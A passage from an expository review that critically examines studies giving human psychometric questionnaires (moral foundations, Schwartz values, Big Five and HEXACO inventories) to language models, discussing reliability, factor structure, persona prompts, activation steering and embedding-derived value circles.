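Jung and colleagues deliberately left out alpha and factor analysis. Like Sühr and colleagues, they argue that nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would look like, whether its members are personas or separate models.

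They did not apply this argument to their own test of validity, which correlates scores across the same 17 models. Based on studies of people, they expected a weak to moderate positive correlation between Authority and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) and a weak negative correlation between Fairness and hostile sexism (the belief that women try to control men). They found rank correlations of 0.43 and −0.37, and concluded that the expected relationships hold in models.

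The evidence for this is thin. With 17 respondents, a rank correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.41 if one tests only in the expected direction. The Authority correlation reaches only the lower threshold, and the Fairness correlation reaches neither. The 17 models also come from only five families, and Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on data from psychological experiments, so there are fewer than 17 independent observations. The Authority correlation may also reflect a response bias, since a model that tends to agree with statements would score high on both scales. Jung and colleagues found that the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks, such as giving advice and writing reference letters, correlated only weakly or even negatively with their test scores.

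### Steering models on the Norwegian questionnaire

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used a much larger human reference sample than either earlier study, with 1,282 Norwegian web panel respondents who answered the questionnaire in September 2021. The Norwegian form scores each answer from 1 to 6, so a foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36.

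| Foundation | Mean | Alpha | Correlation with Care | with Fairness | with Loyalty | with Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 0.62 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The subscales form two clusters. Care and Fairness go together, as do Loyalty, Authority and Purity, which matches the theory's own distinction between "individualizing" and "binding" foundations. The clusters are even tighter than they look, because noise in the scores weakens the correlations between them. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For Care and Fairness, that gives

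$$\frac{0.61}{\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.97$$

and for Loyalty and Authority 0.96. In this sample, the questionnaire can hardly tell Care from Fairness or Loyalty from Authority, in line with the trouble that the five-factor model has had in other human samples. If a model rates Care and Fairness almost alike, it does nothing that Norwegians don't also do.

Andersen and Dichas gave the questionnaire to six open models, two of them built for Norwegian. They showed each item in a fresh conversation and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6 as its next output, rather than having it write an answer. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, so a model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 scores 4.5.

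Three of the six models failed the attention items, yet their scores resembled human scores. A model that assigns equal probability to the six digits scores 3.5 on every item and 21 on every foundation, and 21 is within about a point of the Norwegian averages for Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Average scores alone therefore can't show whether a model has responded to the content of the items.

Andersen and Dichas flipped the numbers in their reversal test, so that 1 stood for the strongest agreement and 6 for the strongest disagreement. In the reversal test by Jung and colleagues, each answer kept its number, so it would not detect a model that prefers the digit 5 whatever it means. The flipped numbering would. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing the attention items with the usual numbering and about 30% with the flipped one. The other two attentive models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-14B, passed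 both ways, but flipping the numbers roughly halved the squared Mahalanobis distance between their profiles and the Norwegian average, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. This measure counts a deviation less if people also vary in that direction. Andersen and Dichas saw no way to tell which version was closer to the models' real profiles, so they averaged the two.

They then tried to change the profiles, first with persona prompts. One persona puts protecting the vulnerable first, and another puts loyalty, respect for institutions and tradition first. Both moved the scores of the three attentive models strongly in the intended direction. This doesn't show that Loyalty and Authority are linked in the models, because the second persona description mentions both. A third persona, an ordinary Norwegian in a survey panel, brought the three profiles between 44% and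 77% closer to the Norwegian average. It also raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention items under flipped numbering from about 30% to about 98%. That model gave usable answers in both formats only when the prompt included a persona.

The second method, activation steering, changes the model's internal state instead of its instructions. Andersen and Dichas gave the model one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then computed the difference between the average activations the two sentences produced at layer 15. While the model answered the questionnaire, they added five times this difference at the same layer to push it toward loyalty, or subtracted the same amount to push it toward betrayal. If the model has a separate internal representation of what the Loyalty subscale measures, its Loyalty score should rise and fall with the steering while its other scores stay roughly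 the same. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 E4B, the model that kept the most differentiation between foundations.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Pushing Gemma toward loyalty raised Loyalty by 5.7 points, Authority by more than 8 and Purity by about 6, and lowered Care and Fairness by nearly 8 each. Two findings are evidence against reading this as the human binding cluster appearing inside the model. Among Norwegians, Loyalty correlates positively with Care and Fairness, so people who score higher on Loyalty do not tend to score lower on these two. And pushing Gemma toward betrayal should have produced the opposite changes, but Care and Fairness fell again and the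 other three rose again, by smaller amounts.

Steering toward either loyalty or betrayal flattens the profile. Gemma's highest and lowest foundation scores were 12.6 points apart without steering, 3.7 when it was steered toward loyalty and 4.7 when it was steered toward betrayal. In both Qwen3 models, the same vector left the five scores within 0.13 points of each other. The flattening can be mistaken for an improvement, because steering Gemma toward betrayal reduced its distance to the average Norwegian from 5.42 to 1.87.

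The experiment did not find a direction that moves Loyalty alone, but its results come from one pair of sentences, one layer and one strength. Andersen and Dichas chose the strength after trying several strengths on only one model, NorMistral-7B, which was among the three models that failed the attention items. A vector averaged over many pairs of sentences, or injected at another layer, might separate the foundations better.

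### Which questions about the subscales remain open

Andersen and Dichas state that their design cannot reproduce the human correlations between foundations. When they drew simulated answers from the stored probabilities, the covariances between items fell toward zero. This is unavoidable when each item is asked in a separate conversation, so the result is not evidence about whether a model's answers to the Care items are internally consistent.

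Of the three studies, only that of Nunes and colleagues reports how strongly the items of a subscale correlate, and its respondents are runs of two old models. The other two show that the answers depend on how the questionnaire is presented, which limits what one administration can establish. If reversing the scale changes 12 of 30 answers, a comparison between two models' Care scores should at least use both versions of the scale, though this would still not show that the six Care items measure one thing.

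Testing that requires answers from many different models to all 30 items. Alphas calculated from data like those of Jung and colleagues would be imprecise. With six items and 17 respondents, an alpha of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, which includes both the Claude and the GPT-4 averages above. Even a precise alpha would be hard to interpret, because if some models give higher ratings than others regardless of an item's content, the items of all five subscales will correlate, and so will the subscales.

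None of the three studies fits a factor model to the models' answers, so they don't show whether Care and Fairness are separate factors in models, or whether the Care items have the same loadings and intercepts in models as in people. Unless the loadings and intercepts are equal, the eight-point gap between Gemma's Care score of 34.7 and the Norwegian average of 26.7 does not show that Gemma cares more, even though both scores use the same numerical scale.

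## The Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Schwartz circle

None of the three studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire compared the full set of correlations in model answers with those in human answers. The comparison is easier with the PVQ-RR, because human answers to it have one well-supported pattern, the circle of 19 values. Rozen and colleagues looked for this circle in model answers. They asked whether many conversations with one model yield answers like those of a human population, in which people who care a lot about power tend to care less about benevolence.

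### Six models and five prompts

Rozen and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model filled in the questionnaire 300 times with each prompt, half the time with items about a man and half with items about a woman. They ran the whole procedure at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. Each prompt contained all 57 items and asked for ratings without reasoning, so each run produced one complete set of answers.

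The five prompts were the plain instructions and the four kinds of persona prompt, which used a name, demographic details, a biography or a value anchor. The anchors come from a different questionnaire, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, which describes each of the 19 values in a phrase and adds a twentieth phrase for animal welfare. For example, the anchor for conformity to rules is "obeying all rules and laws". No anchor repeats a PVQ-RR item, but both questionnaires cover the same values, and some anchors closely resemble PVQ-RR items.

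### From correlations to a map

Each answer sheet gives 19 value scores. Correlating every pair of values across the 300 sheets gives 171 correlations, too many to compare by eye. Multidimensional scaling, which also produced the human circle, converts each correlation into a distance, for example by subtracting it from 1. It then places the values on a plane so that the distances between them match these numbers as closely as possible.

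For example, with four values, if neighbouring values correlate at 0 and opposite values at −0.41, the distances are 1 and 1.41. These are the side and diagonal of a square, so the four values fit exactly on its corners. With 19 values an exact fit is almost never possible, so the map is the closest approximation.

Only the distances on such a map carry meaning. Turning it, flipping it or moving it sideways changes nothing, so two maps can look different merely because one is upside down. Procrustes analysis removes these differences before comparing the maps. It centres both on the same point, then rotates and rescales the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one:

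$$d = \min_{s,\,R}\ \sum_i \lVert h_i - s\,R\,m_i \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the positions of value $i$ on the human and the model map, $R$ is a rotation or reflection, and $s$ is a change of scale. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) normalise $d$ to run from 0 for identical maps to 1. Rozen and colleagues report scores between 0.10 and 0.92, which fits this range. Their human map comes from the same 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed.

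Even unrelated maps usually score below $d = 1$, because the procedure picks the rotation that fits best. If a model's map were round like the human one but had its labels shuffled at random, $1 - d$ would average about $3/(2(n-1))$ for $n$ values. For 19 values that is 0.08, so chance would give a $d$ of about 0.92.

### The circle depends on the prompt

The table shows $d$ for each model and prompt at temperature 0. Gemma 2 27B is missing two entries because some values had no variance under the plain prompt and its answers to the demographic prompt were unusable.

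| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Biography | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map is no more similar to the human one than a randomly labelled map, and Gemini Pro's is only slightly better. With value anchors, all six models come close to the human circle.

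The plain prompt's scores at temperature 0 are not very meaningful, because the answers hardly varied between runs. If a model answers deterministically, the 300 runs contain only two different answer sheets, one for the items about a man and one for the items about a woman. Every correlation between two values is then exactly 1, −1 or undefined. At temperature 0.7 the runs differ more, but only through random sampling, and the scores are erratic. Gemini Pro improved to 0.69, while Gemma 2 9B went from 0.42 to 0.82.

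Rozen and colleagues conclude from their results with the plain prompt that one cannot treat language models as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The models' inconsistent answers to items about the same value support this conclusion, but the negligible variance between runs does not, because firm and coherent values would also produce it.

A model can produce the circle even when the prompt mentions no values. At temperature 0.7, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 (lower is better) with only titles and surnames and 0.11 with value anchors, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15) than with anchors (0.17). GPT-4 did about as well with biographies it had written as with anchors at both temperatures. These models apparently infer a coherent value profile from a surname or a hobby. Gemini Pro did not do this when given names, and scored 0.71.

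The two Llama models also answered the items one after another instead of all at once. Anchors again gave the best scores, 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger one, so the circle does not depend on the model seeing the whole questionnaire in advance. However, for three of the four prompts, the reported scores are identical at both temperatures in both models, which is unlikely for separate runs and may be a reporting error.

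The average ranking of the values was much less sensitive to the prompt. For many combinations of model and prompt, its rank correlation with the human ranking exceeded 0.8, although GPT-4 with the plain prompt was a clear exception. With anchors, every model ranked benevolence–caring among its top four values and the two kinds of power at the bottom, as people do. Some values in the middle of the human ranking were placed very differently. Universalism–nature is twelfth among people, with a centred score of −0.10, but fourth for anchored GPT-4, with a score of 0.98.

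A human-like ranking of values doesn't show whether the correlations between them form the Schwartz circle, because the ranking depends only on average scores. Shuffling each value's scores separately among the 300 answer sheets would leave every average unchanged but remove the correlations. The ranking under anchors is also less informative than it looks. If each anchor appears about equally often, the anchors' effects largely cancel out in the average, leaving mostly the model's default ranking, perhaps the model's representation of what people generally value.

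### Why anchoring produces a circle

To understand why anchors work so well, Rozen and colleagues put the 19 values in their theoretical order. They shifted the scores for each anchor so that the anchored value came first, then averaged the shifted curves. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values on the opposite side of the circle scored lowest. A sine curve fitted this pattern well in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

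The circle of correlations follows from this curve almost by algebra. Suppose that a value at angle $\theta_v$ gets the following score when the anchor is at angle $\theta_a$:

$$x_v = m_v + A\cos(\theta_v - \theta_a) + \varepsilon$$

where $m_v$ is the value's average score, $A$ is the strength of the anchoring and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values $v$ and $w$ across all runs is

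$$r_{vw} = \frac{A^2}{A^2 + 2\sigma^2}\,\cos(\theta_v - \theta_w)$$

The correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are on the circle. With $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, neighbours correlate at 0.63, values a quarter turn apart at 0, and opposites at −0.67. Multidimensional scaling places the values in a circle in the right order.

This derivation doesn't require a population of different individuals. The model's answers only have to reflect that someone who values obedience to rules probably also values tradition and probably doesn't crave excitement. A psychology student who had read Schwartz could do the same by filling in the questionnaire 20 times, pretending each time that a different value mattered most to them. The correlations across the 20 questionnaires would form a clear circle, which would show that the student understood the theory but not what the student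 values.

Rozen and colleagues point out that no prompt specified how to answer for all the values. Each anchor covers one value, and the model has to infer the answers for the other 18. The result is evidence that the models have learned which human values go together, although the differences between respondents still come from the anchors.

The score also largely ignores how strong the correlations are, because Procrustes analysis rescales the maps. In *Value Faces* (2026), which measures the values participants demonstrate in conversations, correlations fall only from 0.26 between neighbouring values to −0.17 between opposite ones. A set of anchored runs with correlations of 0.63 and −0.67 would have the same circular order and could get an excellent score despite being far more regular. Simulated survey respondents often show stronger correlations than humans do.

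Yehudai and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 40-item version of the questionnaire, which measures ten broader values. They used seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each prompt named a value and defined it, for instance by adding that the person values "social status and prestige". They ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7. The similarity to the human map, $1 - d$, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.17 expected from shuffled labels. These figures are labeled correlations in the paper's table, but they are not correlation coefficients.

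They also varied the make-up of the simulated population, because up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Generating that share of respondents without a value prompt raised the average similarity to 0.83, from 0.79 when each value prompt had an equal share. The choice of model mattered more, with averages from 0.74 to 0.87. The effect of the population mix should be small, because unprompted runs of one model are nearly alike, and adding a block of similar respondents near the average shrinks all the covariances by the same proportion, which leaves the correlations almost unchanged.

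The value prompts also draw on knowledge beyond the questionnaire. When Yehudai and colleagues asked the models yes/no questions about politics, prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values led to more agreement with conservative views than prompts for the opposite values, which matches research on people. However, the models seem to rely heavily on the name or description of the value. In a comparison of how values relate to behaviour in models and in people, the average correlation was 0.59 when the model had a value prompt, but 0.42 when it saw only a questionnaire filled in by a value-prompted model.

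### Forty answer sheets from four chatbots

One way around this problem is to drop the personas and let the differences come from the models themselves. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each chatbot filled it in ten times in separate browser tabs. The instructions asked how well each statement matched the personality that the model's creators wanted it to have, rather than how much the described person was like the model, so the answers are partly guesses about a company's intentions.

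For the reliability analysis, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues pooled the 40 answer sheets and combined the 19 values into ten. Alpha ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. Stimulation has three items, so its alpha implies an average inter-item correlation of 0.90. The human alpha for the same items is 0.67, which implies an average correlation of 0.40. The researchers judged the reliability good and also reported that the average answers from the two halves of the runs agreed well.

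Most of this consistency probably comes from differences between the four chatbots. A discriminant analysis, which looks for the combination of value scores that best tells groups apart, separated them almost completely. On the best combination, 92% of the variance lay between chatbots and only 8% between runs of the same chatbot. If Claude 2 rates all three stimulation items lower than Bard does in every run, the items correlate strongly across the 40 sheets. This shows that the two chatbots differ consistently, but the ten runs repeat a single difference and shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

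The correlations between values have the same weakness. With only four independent respondents, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so half of such correlations would exceed 0.5 in absolute size. In the data of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 11 of 45 do. They calculated significance as if the 40 sheets were independent, which greatly overstates the evidence.

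They saw a similarity to Schwartz's model in the strong correlations, such as the positive one between conformity and tradition and the negative one between security and self-direction. The full set of correlations looks much less like a circle. Of the ten pairs of neighbouring values, four correlate clearly positively, three are close to zero and three are clearly negative. Two neighbouring pairs that should go together, self-direction and stimulation, and security and conformity, correlate at −0.47 and −0.46. Stimulation and security, which should conflict, correlate at 0.28.

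To assess construct validity, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues ran a separate confirmatory factor analysis for each value. They required a CFI and a Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), a related measure of fit, above 0.90, and disregarded RMSEA because it depends on sample size.

| Value | Result | Meets both cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | CFI 0.97, TLI 0.94 | Yes |
| Security | CFI 0.98, TLI 0.95 | Yes |
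| Tradition | CFI 0.97, TLI 0.94 | Yes |
| Self-direction | CFI 0.97, TLI 0.94 | Yes |
| Power | CFI 0.92, TLI 0.85 | No |
| Universalism | CFI 0.87, TLI 0.80 | No |
| Benevolence | Model did not converge | – |
| Achievement, hedonism, stimulation | Three items each, no fit to test | – |

Four of the ten values passed. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues nonetheless refer in their discussion to an acceptable fit and high loadings for nine of the ten, and report good reliability and validity in their abstract. Even a pass provides little evidence about the Schwartz circle, because a factor model with a single value cannot show whether that value is distinct from its neighbours. They acknowledge that their sample was small.

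The chatbots also resolved two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. All four chose universalism and self-direction in every run, as their questionnaire scores would suggest. But since every chatbot made the same choices, the results can't show that a higher score on a value makes a chatbot more likely to act on it.

### A circle from the wording alone

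If the circle in anchored answers comes from knowledge of which values go together, one might recover it without having a person or model answer the questionnaire. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They ran the texts of the 57 PVQ-RR items through embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

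Pellert and colleagues treat each position in the embedding as if it were a respondent. A human data set has one rating per person for each item, and the embeddings have one number per position for each item, so the same statistics can be computed from both. Two items correlate if their numbers rise and fall together across positions.

Raw embeddings produce almost no negative correlations. All the items are short English sentences about what matters to somebody, and the embeddings reflect this similarity as well as the differences, so even a sentence about dominating others and one about tolerance come out as similar. This is a serious problem for value theory because a circle needs opposites. Earlier researchers retrained their models on contradictory sentences or ignored the sign of the correlations.

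Pellert and colleagues solved this problem by averaging the embeddings of all 57 items and subtracting this average from each one. They call the method SQuID and trace the idea to arithmetic with word vectors. If each position in the embeddings is treated as a respondent, subtracting its average over all the items is the same centring that researchers apply to human PVQ-RR scores. Random numbers in place of embeddings gave an average alpha of −0.05, about what the subtraction alone produces.

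They tested five embedding models. The best was Linq-Embed-Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters, whose results resemble the human data in several ways:

| Measure | Embeddings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha of the 19 values | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Alpha of humility | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Alpha of face | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Alpha of security–societal | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Humility is the weakest scale in both columns, which suggests that part of its weakness with human respondents comes from the wording of its items. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, so a linear model explained 55% of their variance.

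Pellert and colleagues then made a map by multidimensional scaling and fitted it to the human map by Procrustes analysis. The values formed a circle, with universalism opposite power. Tucker's phi was 0.88 for one dimension and 0.82 for the other, which they call fair similarity. Human groups mostly score higher, and all 49 have a phi above 0.90 on at least one dimension. If the map is about as wide as it is tall, phi values of 0.88 and 0.82 correspond to a $d$ of roughly 0.28. By that rough conversion, the wording of the items alone gives a more human-like circle than four of the six models did when they answered under different names at temperature 0, but a less human-like one than any model did with value anchors.

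The other four embedding models did worse. Google's Gemini embeddings reached 0.72 and 0.78, and a small model that other researchers had trained on personality items reached only 0.53 and 0.26. The circle therefore does not appear in every embedding, and depends on how well the model represents the meaning of the sentences.

How well a model reproduces the Schwartz circle may also depend on whether it has seen the questionnaire before. The PVQ-RR and many papers about it are online, so the training data may have included the items together with explanations of which values oppose each other. Pellert and colleagues consider this a minor concern because they gave the models no hint that the aim was to reconstruct a value structure. That argument is not very strong, since training can shape how a model represents these sentences whether or not anyone mentions the aim. New items that express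 the same values in unfamiliar words would be a better test.

If memorisation does not explain the embedding results, some of the human structure may come from people giving similar answers to sentences with similar meanings. The remaining 45% of the variance could reflect human motives that the wording doesn't contain, noise in the human answers or biases in the training text, and Pellert and colleagues do not separate these. A circle in a language model's answers does not show that the model has value priorities, because a program that only represents the meaning of the items, and never rates them, can produce much the same circle.

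### Value directions inside a model

The circle may also exist in a model's internal activations when it writes ordinary text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for it in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 26,000 real user questions that touch on values and had each model answer them, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a given value. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. They then computed a direction for that value by subtracting the average activation in answers that did not express it from the average in answers that did.

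Each value has two directions, one from the spontaneous answers and one from the instructed answers. Han and colleagues extracted the component the two share and called it the shared axis. They reduced the ten shared axes in Qwen2.5 7B to two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of the variance, and the values formed clusters that match the theory's four broad domains. The map made from the contrast between spontaneous and instructed directions did not show this structure.

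They measured the fit to the theoretical circle as $1 - d$ and repeated the calculation with random directions in place of the shared axes.

| Model | Four domains: shared axes | Four domains: random | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

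Han and colleagues call the alignment for the four domains strong. But a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is weaker evidence of alignment for four points than for 19, because four points can be rotated and stretched to fit four others fairly well by chance. Shuffled labels should give about 0.5, and they got 0.46 to 0.56 when they shuffled theirs.

For the ten values, the shared axes clearly beat shuffled labels, which scored 0.17. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, they did no better than random directions. Only Qwen2.5 7B clearly beat both baselines, and its score of 0.29 is far below the 0.71 to 0.88 that Yehudai and colleagues got from questionnaire answers with value prompts. This comparison is only approximate because their target was a map of human data, not an idealised circle.

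Adding a value's spontaneous direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B raised its questionnaire score for that value by 1.9 points on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values. The instructed direction raised it by 2.4 points. These increases are somewhat inflated because Han and colleagues chose the layer for this intervention by its effect on the same questionnaire, but the directions also had the intended effect on separate dilemmas and free-form answers. Together, these results are good evidence that each direction carries information about its value. So far, only one of the three models gives modest evidence that the ten directions also follow the human order.

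## Fitting the human factor model of personality to model answers

None of the studies of Schwartz values or moral foundations fitted one factor model to the answers of both people and language models and compared the parameters. Researchers have come closest with personality inventories, which work much like value questionnaires and have a known factor structure in people. Researchers using either kind of questionnaire also have the same difficulty obtaining a sample of respondents from a language model.

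The analogy is weak in two places. Personality theorists intend the main traits to be nearly independent, so the items should fall into separate blocks, whereas neighbouring Schwartz values overlap by design. Personality inventories also mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while the PVQ-RR and the MFQ-30 have only forward-keyed ones. A model that tends to agree with everything gives inconsistent answers on a personality inventory, which worsens the fit of the factor model. On a value questionnaire, the same tendency shifts all the answers in the same direction and can raise alpha. A value questionnaire could therefore pass where a personality inventory fails, simply because its items are all keyed the same way.

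### Three models and one hundred personas

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2). The BFI-2 has 60 items, 12 for each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Each trait has three facets of four items each. The facets of extraversion, for example, are sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

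Without personas, the model gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1. The researchers therefore took 100 personas from a public dataset of dialogues and counted each as a respondent. Each persona was a few short statements about a fictional person's job, diet or hobbies. In one setting the model answered all 60 items in one conversation, and in another it answered each item in a new conversation. A third setting used no personas, and the researchers created variation by fixing the model's first answer in advance.

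The table shows the results for personas who answered in one conversation. The alphas and the one-factor results are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait: CFI | RMSEA | All five traits at once: CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
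| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Sühr and colleagues require a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. No row meets both cut-offs in either analysis, and that includes the human answers. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's, so this column alone gives no reason to treat GPT-4 differently from a human sample.

A factor model with all five traits fits the human answers clearly better than the language models' answers, but the comparison is uneven because the human figures come from a different questionnaire, the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers. A 60-item factor model also has 1,700 degrees of freedom, and with only 100 respondents the usual fit statistics are poor even for a correct model.

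The language models look worse in a comparison that splits each trait into its three facets. The CFI for people rises from 0.79 to 0.90, while GPT-4's falls from 0.78 to 0.55. The code in the appendix fixes the correlations between facets at zero for the language models' answers, but the human figure comes from the original BFI-2 validation, which probably let the facets correlate. An alpha of 0.87 over 12 items implies an average inter-item correlation of 0.36, which is possible only if items from different facets also correlate. Part of GPT-4's drop may therefore come from fixing the correlations between facets at zero.

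Stronger evidence comes from a principal component analysis, which looks for the five dimensions that capture the most variation without assuming which items belong together. In human answers, the items of each trait load on their own component, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign, so a table of loadings sorted by trait shows five blocks. None of the three models produced these blocks in any setting. GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent, and Llama 2 without personas had only two components.

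The personas may be partly responsible. Someone who loves hiking could be conscientious or careless, so the model has to fill in most of the profile, and 100 such descriptions may not vary along five independent dimensions. Personas written to differ on all five traits would help, but they would also put the expected structure into the prompts, as value anchors do with the Schwartz circle.

### Agreement with opposite statements

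Sühr and colleagues also gave the 50 IPIP markers to the three models without personas and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled in the questionnaire online. They measured what they call agree bias. Let $\bar{x}_F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $\bar{x}_R$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6, and the bias is the difference between the two averages after the flip:

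$$a = \bar{x}_F - (6 - \bar{x}_R) = \bar{x}_F + \bar{x}_R - 6$$

A respondent who answers 5 to everything has a bias of 4, and a consistent respondent has a bias near 0. People averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached about 1.5, the bias of a respondent who averages 4 on statements like "I am extraverted" and 3.5 on statements like "I am introverted". A bias this large is very rare among people (p < 0.005). GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, which is higher than that of 89% of people but within the normal human range.

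The BFI-2's developers had the same problem with human answers and added a factor for acquiescence, which brought the fit close to or above the usual cut-offs. With the same factor added, the software found no solution for any of the language models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separates acquiescence from the traits in 56 models.

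### Good alphas with a poor fit

Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table and by far the worst fit. An alpha of 0.94 over 12 items means that the items correlate at 0.57 on average. The poor fit means that one factor does not account for the pattern of those correlations. This can happen when some items are nearly interchangeable and others are barely related. For a given number of items, alpha depends only on the average correlation, so it does not reflect this pattern.

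Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fails, because the interpretation assumes that all items load equally on one factor. They also report McDonald's hierarchical omega, which makes weaker assumptions. If the factor has a variance of 1, it is

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the loading of item $i$ on the general factor behind the whole subscale and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total. A subscale made of two unrelated blocks of items can have a respectable alpha, but its hierarchical omega is 0, because no factor runs through all the items. The omegas for the language models nevertheless stayed within 0.02 of the alphas. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated them from the one-factor model, which has no facets and so counts everything that the items share as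 the trait.

The alphas still show that GPT-4 plays a persona consistently. With personas, its alpha was 0.90 even when it answered each item in a separate conversation, so that only the persona connected the answers. Without personas, and with only the first answer fixed, alpha fell to 0.65.

Sühr and colleagues dispute an earlier way of establishing that personality scores are valid. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave two personality tests to each model, varied short biographies and instructions over 1,250 administrations, and used the scores to assess reliability and validity. Its alphas for Google's PaLM models were considerably higher than those Sühr and colleagues found. They suggest that PaLM may simulate people better, or that the 300-item inventory in the 2023 study is more reliable because it is longer. They can't tell which explanation is right, and if it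 is the first, their result may not hold for other models.

### Repeated runs of three GPT models

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg collected new human answers to compare with those of language models in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025). They recruited 401 people to match the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 365 after removing those who were inattentive or answered too fast. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each answered the same questions 401 times, without personas. Each run was treated as one respondent, with a temperature drawn at random between 0 and 1.

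The respondents answered two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six personality traits, including honesty-humility. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". As in the PVQ-RR, respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each statement is like them. The Dark Side scale was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so these two models could not have memorised it.

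GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way in every run, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. The dark-trait answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a preliminary check of whether the items share enough variance to form factors. This left only those two models' HEXACO-60 answers for factor analysis.

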